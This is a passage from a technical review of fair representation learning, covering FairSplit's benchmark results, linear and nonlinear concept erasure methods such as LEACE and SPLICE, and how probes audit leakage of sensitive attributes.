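Shkabrii and colleagues take the bound as a reason to keep the Fair Space small. But $d_f$, the number of coordinates, enters only in the last step of the derivation, as a worst case in which every weight is as large as the largest one. Stopping one step earlier gives a bound that is at least as tight and does not contain $d_f$.

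On trained models, the bound was 2.0 times the measured gap in scores on Adult, 2.4 times on CelebA, 5.5 times on UTKFace and 14.3 times on COMPAS, where the smallest group makes up 5% of the data. The bounds for Adult and CelebA are fairly tight for a worst-case guarantee. Anyone with the trained classifier and the test data can measure the gap directly, so the bound is more useful for other classifiers. It covers any linear classifier on the same coordinates whose weights stay below $B$, including one trained later. It does not cover nonlinear classifiers or, as the earlier example with a cut-off of 1.5 showed, the gap in final decisions.

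### Results on Adult, CelebA and COMPAS

For each method, Shkabrii and colleagues chose the setting with the smallest parity gap among those that kept at least 95% of the average precision of ordinary training on validation data. Each cell of the table lists ordinary training first and FairSplit second. The worst-case gap is the largest parity gap at any cut-off.

| Dataset | Base-rate gap | Parity gap | True-positive gap | Worst-case gap | Average precision |
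|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 40.0 | 52.8 / 18.3 | 36.8 / 2.6 | 53.4 / 19.6 | 84.5 / 80.4 |
| Adult | 19.8 | 19.4 / 1.0 | 9.3 / 8.2 | 36.6 / 19.8 | 76.7 / 72.9 |
| COMPAS | 26.6 | 35.2 / 16.8 | 24.9 / 23.8 | 58.8 / 32.9 | 69.1 / 66.8 |

CelebA is the most convincing case. FairSplit had the smallest parity gap of the nine methods tested, although a method that directly penalizes the largest difference between the groups' score distributions came close, at 20.4 points. FairSplit's true-positive and false-positive rates each differed by only 2.6 points between the groups. By the formula in the first section, these differences can account for at most 2.6 points of the parity gap. The other 16 or so points follow from the groups' base rates, which differ by 40 points. FairSplit is designed for parity, but on this dataset it came closer to equalized odds.

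The Adult result looks even better, with a parity gap of one point and by far the smallest error-rate gaps among the fairness methods. But the same formula shows that these numbers cannot all be small for a classifier that separates high earners from low earners well. About 31% of the men and 11% of the women in the data earn more than $50,000. FairSplit's false-positive rates differ by only 0.1 points, so for men the difference between its true-positive and false-positive rates can be at most

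$$\frac{1.0 + 0.11 \times 8.2 + 0.89 \times 0.1}{0.198} \approx 10 \text{ points}$$

For ordinary training, the same reasoning gives a difference of at least 53 points. Shkabrii and colleagues mention that the predicted scores on Adult cluster in a narrow range below 0.5, which would explain this. At a cut-off of 0.5, the classifier predicts a high income for very few people, which leaves little room for the rate of positive predictions to differ between groups. Its average precision stays high because that measure depends only on the order of the scores. Getting more positive predictions requires lowering the cut-off, and the parity gap at the worst cut-off is 19.8 points. Two methods that penalize predictions directly keep this worst-case gap to about 11 points.

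On COMPAS, the task is to predict whether a defendant will reoffend within two years, and the four groups combine gender with age. FairSplit halved the parity gap but hardly changed the true-positive gap. Shkabrii and colleagues emphasize the parity gap averaged over all cut-offs from 0 to 1. FairSplit reduced this average from 17.9 to 1.2 points, compared with 6.7 for the next-best method. However, the average is also small when scores lie close together. A classifier that gave everyone a score between 0.49 and 0.51 could not exceed 2 points, even if it ranked every member of one group above every member of another. Since the worst-case gap was still 32.9 points, some of the apparent improvement probably comes from a narrower range of scores. The smallest group, young women, has only about 260 people in the whole dataset, so any comparison involving it is uncertain.

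## Can a finished representation be split by projection?

The training methods described so far need access to the network and the computing power to train it. A hospital or lender may have only a finished representation, such as embeddings from another company's language model. It can still split the representation by finding the directions that carry the sensitive attribute and projecting them out of the data. The remaining directions serve as the target subspace.

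In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues identified a gender direction in word embeddings and projected it out of words that should be neutral. *Null It Out* (2020), by Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, uses linear classifiers to find the directions to remove. Its method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a classifier to predict $S$ and then projects the data onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors whose inner product with the weights is zero. One projection is usually not enough, because several directions can each partly reveal $S$. The method therefore repeats both steps on the projected data until no linear classifier predicts $S$ better than chance.

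This repetition can destroy useful information. Suppose a representation has coordinates $z_1$ and $z_2 = z_1 + S$, where $z_1$ and $S$ are independent and each is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Since $z_2 - z_1 = S$, a classifier with weights $(-1, 1)$ predicts $S$ perfectly. Projecting onto its nullspace replaces both coordinates with their average, $z_1 + S/2$, which is still correlated with $S$. The next classifier uses this correlation, and the next projection sends every point to the origin. This erases $z_1$, although deleting $z_2$ alone would have removed all information about $S$.

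### Linear guardedness

The example comes from Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, who write it as $X_2 = X_1 + Z$. They worked out exactly what a projection has to achieve. Linear guardedness, as noted earlier, means that no linear predictor of $S$ beats a constant guess. Belrose and colleagues require this for every convex loss, a class that includes squared error and the log loss of logistic regression, and prove that it is equivalent to two simpler conditions:

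- Every group has the same average representation.
- Every coordinate has zero covariance with $S$.

The equivalence of these two takes one line. If $S$ is 1 for group A and 0 for group B, and A's share of the population is $p$, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(z_i, S) = p(1-p)\,\big(E[z_i \mid A] - E[z_i \mid B]\big)$$

so the covariance is zero exactly when the averages match.

Equal averages imply guardedness because, when the groups have the same average representation, no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess. With a convex loss, replacing each person's score with the average score of their group cannot raise the average loss. Since the predictor is linear, groups with the same average representation also have the same average score, so this replacement gives everyone the same score.

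For the converse, start with a logistic regression that ignores the representation and gives everyone the probability $p$. The slope of its average loss with respect to the weight on coordinate $i$ is

$$E[(p - S)\,z_i] = -\mathrm{Cov}(z_i, S)$$

If any covariance differs from zero, a small change to that weight lowers the loss, and the constant guess is not the best predictor.

This result explains what went wrong with the repeated projections. In the example, the groups' averages differ only in $z_2$, so the direction to remove is $(0, 1)$. The classifier's weights pointed along $(-1, 1)$ instead, because subtracting $z_1$ helps isolate $S$. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) had already proposed projecting out the difference between the averages. They found that one such projection hid gender about as well as 35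 rounds of nullspace projection, and changed word similarities less.

Guardedness concerns average loss, so a cut-off on a guarded coordinate can still identify the group 75% of the time, as an earlier example showed. Belrose and colleagues state that linear classifiers on guarded data satisfy statistical parity, but their definition of parity compares average scores, so selection rates can still differ. Nonlinear probes can also recover much of the attribute. In one test in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), their accuracy fell only from 88.0% to 84.5% after the projection.

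Guardedness also doesn't automatically carry over to new people. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that the program estimates averages and covariances from a sample, and the guarantee holds for that sample. The estimation error can be large when the representation has many coordinates. Suppose there are 768 uncorrelated, normally distributed coordinates with a standard deviation of 1, and the groups' averages are two standard deviations apart. Before the projection, the best linear classifier identifies the group correctly 84% of the time. After the projection, the best linear classifier on new people is still right about 70% of the time if the program estimates the difference from 1,000 people per group, and about 58% of the time if it uses 10,000 per group.

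### The smallest change that removes the attribute

Many linear maps satisfy the guardedness condition, including one that sends everybody to the same point. Belrose and colleagues therefore look for the map that changes the data least. Their method is called LEACE, for least-squares concept erasure. Let $\Sigma_{zS}$ be the covariances between the representation and the attribute. After multiplication by a matrix $P$, these covariances become $P\,\Sigma_{zS}$, so the problem is

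$$\text{minimize } E\,\|Pz + k - z\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad P\,\Sigma_{zS} = 0$$

The constant $k$ keeps the overall average $\mu$ in place. The solution takes three steps:

1. Whiten the data. If $W$ is the whitening matrix, the new coordinates are $u = W(z - \mu)$.
2. Project orthogonally to remove the direction $a = W\Sigma_{zS}$, which is the only direction in which the whitened data covary with $S$.
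3. Undo the whitening and add back the average.

For an attribute with two values, and a covariance matrix that has an inverse, the steps combine into

$$r(z) = z - W^{-1} a\,\frac{a \cdot W(z - \mu)}{a \cdot a}$$

With more groups, $a$ becomes a small subspace, and the method removes all of it.

Whitening simplifies the minimization because every original coordinate is a weighted sum of the whitened ones, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Changing the weights therefore adds a mean squared error equal to the sum of the squared changes. The smallest change that makes a coordinate uncorrelated with $S$ removes only the part of its weights that lies along $a$. This is the best choice for each coordinate separately, so LEACE also minimizes the change under any other squared distance based on an inner product.

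In the two-coordinate example, whitening can turn $(z_1, z_2)$ into $(z_1, S)$. Setting the second coordinate to zero gives $(z_1, 0)$. Undoing the whitening replaces the second coordinate with the sum of the two, which gives $(z_1, z_1)$. LEACE thus replaces $z_2$ with the part of it that is predictable from $z_1$, while the best orthogonal projection sets $z_2$ to zero. The table compares the two methods on all four possible points.

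| Original point | $S$ | Orthogonal projection | Squared change | LEACE | Squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 2)$ | $+1$ | $(1, 0)$ | 4 | $(1, 1)$ | 1 |
| $(1, 0)$ | $-1$ | $(1, 0)$ | 0 | $(1, 1)$ | 1 |
| $(-1, 0)$ | $+1$ | $(-1, 0)$ | 0 | $(-1, -1)$ | 1 |
| $(-1, -2)$ | $-1$ | $(-1, 0)$ | 4 | $(-1, -1)$ | 1 |

Both maps remove $S$ completely, but the mean squared change is 2 for the orthogonal projection and 1 for LEACE. LEACE is an oblique projection, which moves points along the deleted direction onto a line that is not at right angles to it. Guardedness fixes only the direction to delete, so the designer can choose the subspace on which the points land. An orthogonal projection sends each point to the nearest point of a given subspace, but a different subspace can give a smaller mean squared change. The best subspace depends on the correlations between coordinates. The two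 methods agree when the deleted direction is uncorrelated with the directions perpendicular to it.

If each person's group is available to the program at the time of use, it can make a still smaller change by subtracting the group's average from the person's representation and adding the overall average. Belrose and colleagues call this Oracle LEACE.

### How LEACE performs

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on short biographies labeled with gender and profession. They removed gender from representations produced by the language model BERT. LEACE reduced a linear gender classifier to chance accuracy by deleting a single direction. Nullspace projection did not reach chance with a comparably small change.

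The effect on fairness depended on whether the classifier that predicts professions was retrained. The gap between women and men was measured as the root mean square, over all professions, of the difference in their true-positive rates. Without retraining, the projection reduced this gap from 19.8 to 8.4 points and accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%. Retraining the classifier on the projected data raised accuracy to 78.1% but also raised the gap to 15.8 points. Women and men can have equal average representations overall and still differ on average within a profession, and the retrained classifier could use those differences. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* instead requires equal averages among people with the same target label.

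The benefit of a small change is clearer in a test unrelated to fairness. Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information (such as noun or verb) from every layer of several language models. They compared LEACE with spectral attribute removal, which projects out the same directions orthogonally. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 bits per byte to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with the orthogonal method. Deleting the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. Some increase is expected because a language model needs grammar, but the larger increase with the orthogonal method suggests that it damaged other information too. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the projection's angle, because the orthogonal method also lacked the constant that keeps the average in place.

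Orthogonal projection does have one practical advantage. It never makes a vector longer, whereas oblique projection can. At some layers of some models, LEACE made the representations grow until the computation failed. Belrose and colleagues fixed this by mixing the two projections just enough to keep the total variance from rising. Any such mixture still guards the attribute, because both projections send $\Sigma_{zS}$ to zero and so does every weighted average of them.

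### Keeping the covariance with the target

LEACE does not use the target, so it weakens the target direction unless that direction is orthogonal to the sensitive one after whitening. Holstege and colleagues add a second constraint in their method SPLINCE, first called SPLICE. The projected representation must have zero covariance with $S$ and keep its original covariance with $Y$. They prove that one linear map meets both conditions with the smallest mean squared change to the representation.

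For a target and an attribute with two values each, the map is easy to write in whitened coordinates. Let $a$ be the covariances with $S$, as before, and $b$ the covariances with $Y$. The map must send $a$ to zero and leave $b$ where it is. Take the part of $a$ that is at right angles to $b$, and call it $c$:

$$c = a - b\,\frac{a \cdot b}{b \cdot b} \qquad\qquad u \;\mapsto\; u - a\,\frac{c \cdot u}{c \cdot a}$$

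The map sends $a$ to zero and leaves $b$ unchanged, because $c \cdot b = 0$. When $a$ and $b$ are orthogonal, $c$ equals $a$ and the map is the same as LEACE.

Suppose that half of all loan applicants belong to group A ($S = +1$) and half to group B ($S = -1$), and that half of each group has a steady income ($q = +1$) while the other half does not ($q = -1$). The repayment rates are as follows:

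| | Steady income | No steady income |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 85% | 45% |
| Group B | 55% | 15% |

With $Y = +1$ for repayers and $-1$ for defaulters, the representation $(S, q)$ has covariances of $(0.3, 0.4)$ with the target. LEACE turns it into $(0, q)$, with covariances of $(0, 0.4)$. SPLICE turns it into $(0.75q,\, q)$, which restores the covariances to $(0.3, 0.4)$ by writing a scaled copy of the income signal into the coordinate that held the group. The copy adds no information, so SPLICE's representation carries no more information about repayment than LEACE's.

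A classifier that isn't retrained after the projection will respond to the extra copy. Before the projection, the best linear predictor of $Y$ is $0.3S + 0.4q$. On the LEACE version, this predictor gives $0.4q$, which corresponds to repayment rates of 70% with a steady income and 30% without, the true rates for the two groups combined. On the SPLICE version, it gives $0.625q$, or 81% and 19%. Both versions rank applicants in the same order, but the SPLICE predictions are too extreme.

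SPLICE stretches some vectors by a factor of $1/\sin\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between $a$ and $b$, so the distortion grows as $a$ and $b$ get closer to parallel. The factor is 1.25 in the loan example and would be almost 6 at an angle of 10 degrees. If $a$ and $b$ point along the same line, no linear map can satisfy both constraints, because it would have to remove and preserve the same direction.

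### Stereotypes and facts in a language model

SPLICE suits language models because they should use some information about gender and ignore the rest. If a text makes clear that an engineer is a woman, "she" is the right pronoun, but the word "engineer" alone should not determine the pronoun. Holstege and colleagues tried to remove the stereotype from Llama 2 7B while preserving its use of factual gender. They measured how strongly each affected the model's predictions using exponentiated coefficients, where 1 means no effect.

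| | Stereotype | Factual gender |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| After SPLICE | 0.79 | 24.27 |

Under LEACE, the coefficient for factual gender fell to 12.14. On a logarithmic scale, where zero means no effect, SPLICE reduced the stereotype effect to less than a fifth of its original size and slightly reversed its direction. It strengthened the effect of factual gender by about 16%, while LEACE weakened it by 9%.

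SPLICE therefore worked as designed, and the model relied much more on fact than on stereotype. But SPLICE preserves covariance, not behavior, and the model also responded more strongly to clear facts about gender. This may have the same cause as the extreme predictions in the loan example. Whether the change is welcome depends on the use. It does no harm when the model picks a pronoun, but it could when the model assesses a job application.

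### When the choice of projection makes no difference

For many classifiers, the choice between these projections does not matter. Holstege and colleagues prove that if two projections delete the same directions, an unregularized linear classifier (one trained with no penalty on large weights) makes identical predictions when retrained on the output of either.

The argument is short. Let $P_1$ and $P_2$ be the projections, and ignore constants. Applying a projection twice has the same effect as applying it once, so $P_1$ sends the difference $z - P_1 z$ to zero. Since $P_2$ deletes the same directions, it also sends this difference to zero, and therefore

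$$P_2 z = P_2 P_1 z$$

A linear map converts $P_1 z$ to $P_2 z$, and another converts it back. Every linear score on one representation is therefore also a linear score on the other, and training without a penalty on the weights will find the same best score in both cases. In the two-coordinate example, the orthogonal projection gives $(z_1, 0)$ and LEACE gives $(z_1, z_1)$, so a new classifier can learn the same things from either.

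Experiments on the biographies dataset, Bias in Bios, agree with the theorem. When Holstege and colleagues used all 28 professions and retrained the classifier, the methods tied, although the published paper's abstract reports that SPLICE outperforms other methods on this dataset. The theorem also implies that, at least without regularization, the gap in true-positive rates would still have returned when Belrose and colleagues refitted their classifier, even if they had used an orthogonal projection or SPLICE instead of LEACE.

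The choice still matters in several common situations. If the classifier is not retrained, it applies its old weights to the new coordinates, so its output depends on where the projection put the points. This is usually the case inside a language model, where the projection is meant to avoid the computation needed to retrain the later layers. Those layers are also nonlinear, so the theorem does not cover them.

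Regularization also matters, because a classifier can reach the same score with smaller weights when its input vectors are longer. In the loan example, the SPLICE representation $(0.75q, q)$ is 1.25 times as long as the LEACE representation $(0, q)$, so the weights can be 20% smaller, which reduces a penalty on squared weights by 36%. Training therefore shrinks the income signal less after SPLICE than after LEACE. This can help when the penalty is strong or there is little data, although a designer could get a similar effect by weakening the penalty.

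### Building the constraint into dimension reduction

Researchers often compress data with a linear method before they train a classifier, and they can add the constraint at that stage. Canonical correlation analysis takes two sets of measurements on the same people, such as two kinds of brain scan, and finds weighted sums of each that correlate as strongly as possible. Hou and colleagues wanted these sums to be independent of the sensitive attribute, but they note that this strict constraint may leave no solution. For example, if every weighted sum of the measurements varies more among women than among men, none is independent of sex.

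They therefore require only zero covariance. The program computes the covariances between the measurements and the attribute, restricts the data to the directions at right angles to them, and runs the ordinary analysis on what remains. For a single two-valued attribute, this removes one dimension from each set of measurements. Canonical correlation analysis gives the same sums after any invertible linear recoding of the data, so by the reasoning above, starting from LEACE or SPLICE would give the same result. The method took about half a second on data from 375 people in a study of Alzheimer's disease, compared with 9 and 29 seconds for two earlier fair versions.

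The evidence that it makes diagnosis fairer is weaker. On MRI scans, the parity gap between men and women was 1.0 points with this method and 2.6 with the ordinary analysis, but the ordinary analysis's gap varied by 3.2 points between runs. The AUCs were similar, at 0.773 and 0.782 respectively. Some of the published figures also look like copying errors. The baseline classifier has identical results on two different kinds of scan, and one of the earlier fair methods has identical results on the MRI scans and on synthetic data. Hou and colleagues also used classifiers with curved boundaries, for which zero covariance guarantees nothing. On one of the synthetic datasets, their method had a parity gap of only 2.6 points, but its AUC was 0.53, hardly better than guessing.

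Principal component analysis compresses a single set of measurements by keeping the directions in which they vary most. Kose and Shen, in *Fairness-aware Dimensionality Reduction* (2023), add a penalty on correlation with the attribute instead of a strict constraint. If the columns of $X$ are people, the columns of $Y_c$ are their compressed codes and $s$ lists their genders, the method minimizes

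$$\|X - U Y_c\|^2 + \beta\,\|Y_c\, s\|^2$$

where $U$ has orthonormal columns and rebuilds the data from the codes. On CelebA, with attractiveness as the target and 25 dimensions, the parity gap was 44.0 points with ordinary principal component analysis and 38.0 with the penalty. Accuracy fell from 72.0% to 70.8%. With 50 dimensions, the gap fell by less than two points.

A stronger penalty would probably not have helped, since raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 10 hardly changed the gap. The penalty adds up the codes of tens of thousands of people, so even the smallest weight pushes it almost to zero. The gap may remain because the classifier was a neural network, which can use differences between the groups other than those in their averages. The formula may be another reason. Its solution shifts codes according to each person's gender, much as Oracle LEACE does. Kose and Shen code women as 0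 and men as 1. If they used these values in the penalty without subtracting the average, the solution would move the men's average code to the origin and leave the women's average away from it, so a linear difference between the groups would remain.

A projection can also be part of training, though this gives up the main convenience of working with a finished representation. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) studies networks that compress images for transmission over a noisy channel. The method recomputes the LEACE projection throughout training, so that the encoder can move useful information out of the directions that the projection deletes. On CelebA, target accuracy was 86.3% with this method and 60.7% when LEACE was applied only after training. On FairFace, another face dataset, the figures were 75.6% and 52.7%.

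## How much of the sensitive attribute can still be recovered?

An auditor can measure leakage as Sarhan and colleagues did, by training a new probe on the frozen codes and comparing its accuracy on people outside the training set with the accuracy of guessing. Ordinary accuracy is hard to interpret when the groups differ in size. About 67% of the people in the Adult income data are men, so a probe that always answers "man" is right about 67% of the time. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracies within each group, so this probe scores 50%.

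For two groups, balanced accuracy translates directly into a parity gap. Suppose a probe correctly identifies a share $a_A$ of group A and a share $a_B$ of group B. If a lender approved everyone whom the probe assigned to group A, the parity gap would be

$$a_A - (1 - a_B) = 2b - 1$$

where $b$ is the balanced accuracy. A probe with a balanced accuracy of 75% therefore proves that someone could build a classifier with a 50-point gap from the representation. A low score proves much less, because another probe might do better.

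### How an audit can miss a leak

The training adversary's accuracy is a poor measure of how much of the sensitive attribute can still be recovered. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained text classifiers while an adversary tried to recover the writers' demographic traits. The adversary's accuracy on held-out text fell to chance, but a new classifier trained on the finished representations did substantially better on the same data. This happened across several tasks, traits and datasets. One reason may be that the encoder is trained only against the adversary's current weights. If the adversary has learned that positive values mean "woman", the encoder can flip the sign. The adversary then fails, but a new probe can learn the new sign and recover gender as accurately as before.

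Gonen and Goldberg gave a similar warning about word embeddings in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019). After researchers had removed the gender direction, stereotypically male words still clustered together, as did stereotypically female words. A classifier could therefore still separate the two groups, even though a test that measures only the removed direction will always make the method look successful.

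A new probe can also be too weak. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, describe a representation from which neural networks predicted the attribute no better than chance, while a support vector machine (a classifier that compares each new case with stored examples) reached about 80%. When they compressed the representation and retrained the networks, these did about as well as the support vector machine. The original representation had contained the information, but the networks had trouble learning to use it. A probe of FairNVT's noisy codes, described earlier, gave a misleading result in much the same way.

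Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, measured such a failure with an invertible map that shifts a language model's internal states away from toxic text. A new probe recovered the original toxicity label from the altered states 71.3% of the time. After they undid the map, a probe recovered it 84.9% of the time. Undoing an invertible map adds no information, so the first probe had missed at least 13.6 percentage points of leakage. Anyone who knows the published map can undo it the same way.

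The remedy is to try several kinds of probe and report the best score. Akbari and colleagues take the highest accuracy from ten runs, three with neural networks and seven with support vector machines. They also check accuracy on the training data, because a flexible classifier's failure to fit even that data suggests that the groups overlap. The probe for this check should be only moderately flexible, since a flexible enough one can memorize any finite set of distinct points.

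*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that an unrestricted probe's success may reflect the probe's power more than the representation. This matters less in a leakage audit, which checks whether anyone can recover the attribute, than in research on how a network organizes information. If a probe reliably predicts the attribute better than guessing for people it wasn't trained on, the representation must contain information about the attribute, however much computation the probe needs to extract it.

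The third kind of error comes from reusing data. A LEACE projection makes the groups' average representations exactly equal in the sample used to fit it. A logistic regression probe trained on that same sample makes the same guess for everyone, so it will score at chance on new people even if the projection works badly for them. An auditor therefore needs data from different people to fit the projection, train the probe and test it.

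Each of these samples also has to be large. In the earlier example with 768 coordinates, after a projection fitted on 1,000 people per group, the best linear classifier could still identify a person's group correctly about 70% of the time. A probe that learns the difference between the groups' averages from another 1,000 people per group would be right only about 63% of the time, because its own estimate is noisy.

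### What probes find in FairSplit's subspaces

Shkabrii and colleagues audited FairSplit with two probes, a logistic regression and a neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units. In one set of experiments, they trained a small network on features from CLIP, a large pretrained image model that they kept frozen, for four targets from the CelebA photographs (smiling, youth, high cheekbones and wavy hair). The linear probe predicted gender from the Fair Space with a balanced accuracy between 50% and 64%, so an audit with only this probe would have made the separation look nearly complete. The neural network reached between 89% and 97%. For wavy hair, the two scores were 64.4% and 94.8%.

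On the ResNet-18 network that predicts attractiveness, even the linear probe predicted gender from the Fair Space with 88.2% balanced accuracy, and the neural network probe reached 94.5%. By the formula above, someone could use this Fair Space to build a classifier with a parity gap of 89 points. FairSplit's own classifier had a gap of 18.3 points, compared with 52.8 for ordinary training.

The linear probe did slightly worse, at 85.7%, on the whole representation from ordinary training. FairSplit made gender easier to recover while making the predictions fairer, probably because it trains the network to encode gender in the Sensitive Space. The linear probe reached 94.8% on FairSplit's whole representation, and the same layers compute both spaces, so better gender features are available to both.

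The HSIC penalty can also be close to zero when small differences in the representation reveal the sensitive attribute. Suppose that a coordinate is $+0.05$ for women and $-0.05$ for men, in groups of equal size. A probe can recover gender perfectly by giving this coordinate a large weight, but with the bandwidth of 5 that FairSplit uses on CelebA, the coordinate's HSIC with gender is only about 0.00005. If the values were $+5$ and $-5$, HSIC would be about 0.22. The small coordinate would hardly affect the output of a classifier with small weights, which is consistent with the bound on the parity gap for linear classifiers.

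Shkabrii and colleagues also compared FairSplit with other methods on three datasets. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent, measured on the Fair Space for FairSplit and on the whole representation for ordinary training. The sensitive attribute is gender for Adult, race for UTKFace, and gender combined with age for COMPAS.

| Probe and method | Adult | UTKFace | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50 | 33 | 25 |
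| Linear, ordinary training | 71.7 | 69.4 | 45.1 |
| Linear, FairSplit | 60.5 | 48.9 | 25.3 |
| Neural network, ordinary training | 79.1 | 68.2 | 48.5 |
| Neural network, FairSplit | 78.5 | 60.6 | 35.2 |

FairSplit had the lowest score in every comparison, and on COMPAS the linear probe did no better than guessing. But on Adult, the neural network's scores for all nine methods fell between 78.5% and 80.6%. Some of those methods penalize only the predictions and are not designed to remove the sensitive attribute from the representation. FairSplit is designed to remove it, but had almost no effect against a nonlinear probe on Adult. In one row of the UTKFace results, the neural network did worse than the linear probe, which suggests that a stronger nonlinear probe would recover more of the sensitive attribute.

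### Does the remaining information matter?

Researchers disagree about what such results mean. Akbari and colleagues hold that erasure should protect the attribute against every adversary, since a later user can exploit whatever remains. This is the right standard for the arrangement Zemel and colleagues imagined, in which an impartial party gives a representation to a vendor it does not trust. If the vendor wants to discriminate and can predict gender from the representation with 94.5% accuracy, the representation offers little protection.

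The opposing view is that an auditor should measure the deployed classifier's decisions, because only that classifier affects anyone. The CelebA results partly support this view, since probe accuracy and the parity gap moved in opposite directions. Shkabrii and colleagues take a similar position. They say that FairSplit reduces the linear dependence between the Fair Space and the attribute without removing the attribute entirely, and that complete removal would force any classifier to make errors when base rates differ.

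This argument applies to a linear classifier, but a nonlinear one might use the information that the neural-network probe found. Shkabrii and colleagues therefore tested a nonlinear classifier. On CelebA, the parity gap was 53.7 points with ordinary training and 23.1 with FairSplit. On UTKFace, it was 30.4 and 17.5. FairSplit's gaps with linear classifiers had been 18.3 and 12.6, so the nonlinear classifier used some of the remaining information, but most of the improvement remained.

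This experiment does not settle the dispute. Shkabrii and colleagues evidently trained a new network for each classifier, since the CelebA mask kept 369 coordinates with the nonlinear classifier and 334 with the linear one. The encoder could therefore adapt to the nonlinear classifier while the fairness penalty was still active, whereas a later user would train a classifier on a finished Fair Space with no penalty.

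Such a user can cause harm without intending to. In the biographies experiment in the previous section, just retraining the profession classifier brought back much of the gap between women and men. The measured gaps in decisions are therefore the more relevant evidence while a lender keeps the representation and the classifier inside one system, but the probe results matter more once it shares the representation or retrains the classifier. The Sensitive Space needs protection in either case, because probes predict the attribute from it as accurately as from the whole representation. Shkabrii and colleagues advise anyone who must keep the attribute private to protect the model's parameters.

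### What complete removal would require

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) asks how much of a representation can survive if no probe of any kind may recover the attribute. Let $Z$ be the original representation and $Z'$ the erased one. Perfect erasure means that the mutual information $I(Z'; S)$ is zero. Since the erasure function uses only $Z$, knowing $S$ as well says nothing more about $Z'$, and therefore

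$$I(Z'; Z) = I(Z'; S) + I(Z'; Z \mid S) = I(Z'; Z \mid S) \le H(Z \mid S)$$

The ceiling $H(Z \mid S)$ is the uncertainty about the representation that remains once the group is known. Erasure must give up the rest.

The paper constructs a function that reaches this ceiling under strict conditions. The representation must have finitely many values, and no value can occur in more than one group, so each value identifies a person's group with certainty. The list of probabilities of a group's values must also be the same for every group. The function then matches each value in one group with an equally probable value in every other group and gives the matched values the same code. For example, if group A has the values $x_1$ and $x_2$, group B has $x_3$ and $x_4$, and both values are equally common within each group, the function can send $x_1$ and $x_3$ to one code and $x_2$ and $x_4$ to another,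 which makes each code equally common in both groups.

The ceiling limits how much information the code can keep about the original representation, but that information may be useless for predicting the target. Suppose that two groups of equal size have repayment rates of 60% and 40%, and that the representation records only a person's group and whether they will repay. The two outcomes have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 in one group and 0.4 and 0.6 in the other, so the condition holds. But the function has to give the same code to group A's repayers and group B's defaulters, since each makes up 60% of its group. This code reaches the ceiling of 0.97 bits and hides the group perfectly, but a lender can't use it to predict repayment because exactly half the people with each code will repay.

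If the groups' lists of probabilities differ, the function assigns codes partly at random, which can still hide the attribute perfectly but does not reach the ceiling. The best random assignment is hard to compute, so the paper uses a fast approximation that comes within 0.53 bits of the smallest possible joint entropy for each pair of distributions.

The finite-support assumption is reasonable for a fixed vocabulary of word embeddings. It fits photographs or loan applications less well, since almost every new one has an unseen representation. For these, the program has to estimate the distributions from a sample, and the guarantee depends on how accurate the estimate is. In tests on synthetic data with matching distributions, the method reached the ceiling, while two linear methods leaked the attribute and two nonlinear ones destroyed much of the other information. On real word embeddings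 and on comments encoded by an OpenAI embedding model, it leaked less than the competing methods and preserved about as much information as the nonlinear ones.

### Nonlinear erasure against new probes

In 2025, *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* described removing an attribute so that nonlinear probes cannot recover it as largely an open problem. It argued that some existing methods learn invertible functions, which cannot erase anything, and rely on training to make them almost impossible to invert. Earlier kernel methods map the data into a richer set of features and apply a linear projection there. This stops linear classifiers on those features from recovering the attribute, but not other classifiers.

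Obliviator, Akbari and colleagues' method, removes the attribute gradually. In each round, a small network reduces HSIC between its output and the attribute while keeping HSIC with the original representation high. If target labels are available, it also keeps HSIC with the target high. A second step selects nonlinear features that preserve useful information and have no covariance with the attribute. The repetition appears necessary, since a network trained in a single round stopped improving before attribute prediction fell to chance.

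Akbari and colleagues tested Obliviator on the biographies dataset and on two collections of tweets in which the attribute is the writer's race, inferred from dialect. The best earlier methods left probes between 8 and 14 points above a constant guess, while Obliviator brought them close to it. Simai and colleagues report that the erasure also removed much of the information about profession in the biographies. Before erasure, a classifier predicted the profession from BERT representations with about 80% accuracy. Once Obliviator had reduced gender accuracy to about 56% (always guessing the more common gender gives 53.7%), profession accuracy was down to 61% with target labels and 56% without them.

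Simai and colleagues' method kept profession accuracy at 74% for the same gender accuracy, without using profession labels. It supplies the attribute separately when rebuilding the original representation, as the variational fair autoencoder of Louizos and colleagues does, so that the code can leave the attribute out. Training also penalizes HSIC between the code and the attribute. They prove that perfect reconstruction and perfect independence together would reach the same ceiling as before, $H(Z \mid S)$. The proof assumes that everything else in the representation is independent of the attribute, which is rarely true of data about people.

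They then tested the finished codes with three more kinds of probe. The table shows the probes' accuracy, in percent, in predicting the sensitive attribute.

| Probe | Biographies (gender) | Tweets, mention task (race) | Tweets, sentiment task (race) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 53.7 | 50.1 | 63.1 |
| Neural network, four layers | 55.6 | 52.9 | 64.1 |
| Support vector machine | 54.3 | 56.0 | 63.8 |
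| Nearest neighbors | 56.8 | 57.3 | 62.4 |

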